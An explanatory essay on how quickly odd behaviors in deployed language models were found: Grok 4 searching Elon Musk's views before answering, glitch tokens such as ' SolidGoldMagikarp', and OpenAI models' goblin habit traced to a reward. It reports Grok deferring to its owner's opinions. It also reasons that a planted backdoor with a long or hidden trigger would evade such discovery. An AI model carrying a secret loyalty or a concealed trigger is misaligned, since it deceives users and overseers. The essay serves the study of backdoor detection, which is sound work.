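People have discovered strange behavior in widely used models, sometimes very quickly. Nobody appears to have planted any of the behaviors in the table, and none had a secret key, so the table shows how long discovery takes when nobody is trying to prevent it.

| Behavior | Time to discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions | About two days | Users could see its searches |
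| GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't repeat certain strings | About four years after GPT-2's release | Researchers were studying the models' vocabulary |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 had the same problem | About a month or less | Testers knew what to try |
| OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins | About four months to the first clue to the cause | The word became more and more common |

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 late on a Wednesday in July 2025, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). By Friday, several users had noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's position before answering a controversial question. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok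 searched Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

The behavior depended on the wording, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran other searches and wrote a long comparison. When another user asked for the model's own view, Grok searched for its previous statements and answered "Palestine". But many people ask a chatbot for its opinion, so wording that could trigger the behavior came up often. Users could also read the search terms. If Grok had shown only its one-word answer, they would have had little reason to connect it with Musk.

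Willison thought the behavior was probably unintended, since the model's standing instructions didn't mention Musk. A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for the views of its company or owner. xAI added an instruction not to rely on those views, which can suppress the behavior but doesn't change the weights. Grok is apparently the deployed model that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites, but an adversary who wanted to keep a loyalty secret would not let users see such searches.

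The strings that models couldn't repeat are called glitch tokens, and they took much longer to find. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found them by chance while grouping the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how similarly the model represents them. Some odd strings kept appearing near the center. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one of these strings, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Another OpenAI model responded to some of the strings with insults.

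They then had a GPT-3 model repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time. After further tests on ChatGPT, 374 tokens still caused problems, and the researchers classed about 133 as truly weird. They suspect that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text, so the models had hardly ever seen these tokens. A few people already knew about the effect. In the February 2 post *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user described using such tokens to tell related models apart. By February 14, OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT.

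Similar faults kept appearing in later models, but people found them faster. In June 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior* (Willison, 2023) reported that GPT-4 misread the token " davidjl", which may come from the username of someone who posted more than 160,000 times in a Reddit forum about counting. In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) linked to an exploration of two newly released Chinese models. By then, testers had a simple method of asking a model to repeat each token in turn and checking whether it could.

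This method works because a computer can easily test every token in a vocabulary the size of DeepSeek's, which has about 128,000. But a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's allows 2.5 billion combinations of two tokens and about 127 trillion of three, so searching this way for a trigger even three tokens long is impractical. A glitch token is also easy to detect because the model fails to repeat it, whereas a backdoored model might repeat its trigger perfectly and misbehave only when asked for code.

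A harmless verbal habit spread through several OpenAI models before anyone could explain it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. No test score changed sharply, and a single goblin in an answer looked like a joke. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. Mentions rose further after GPT-5.4 appeared in March 2026, and an investigation then found the first link to the cause, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

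OpenAI had trained the models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and part of the reward favored answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest. The setting worked a little like a backdoor trigger, but it was common enough that investigators could compare many answers with and without it. A backdoor that misfires once a day among a billion answers would not produce a trend like this.

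Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI also found the cause too late for its next model, GPT-5.5, which was already in training and had the habit too. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It could make these changes because it knew which word to look for and still had its training records.
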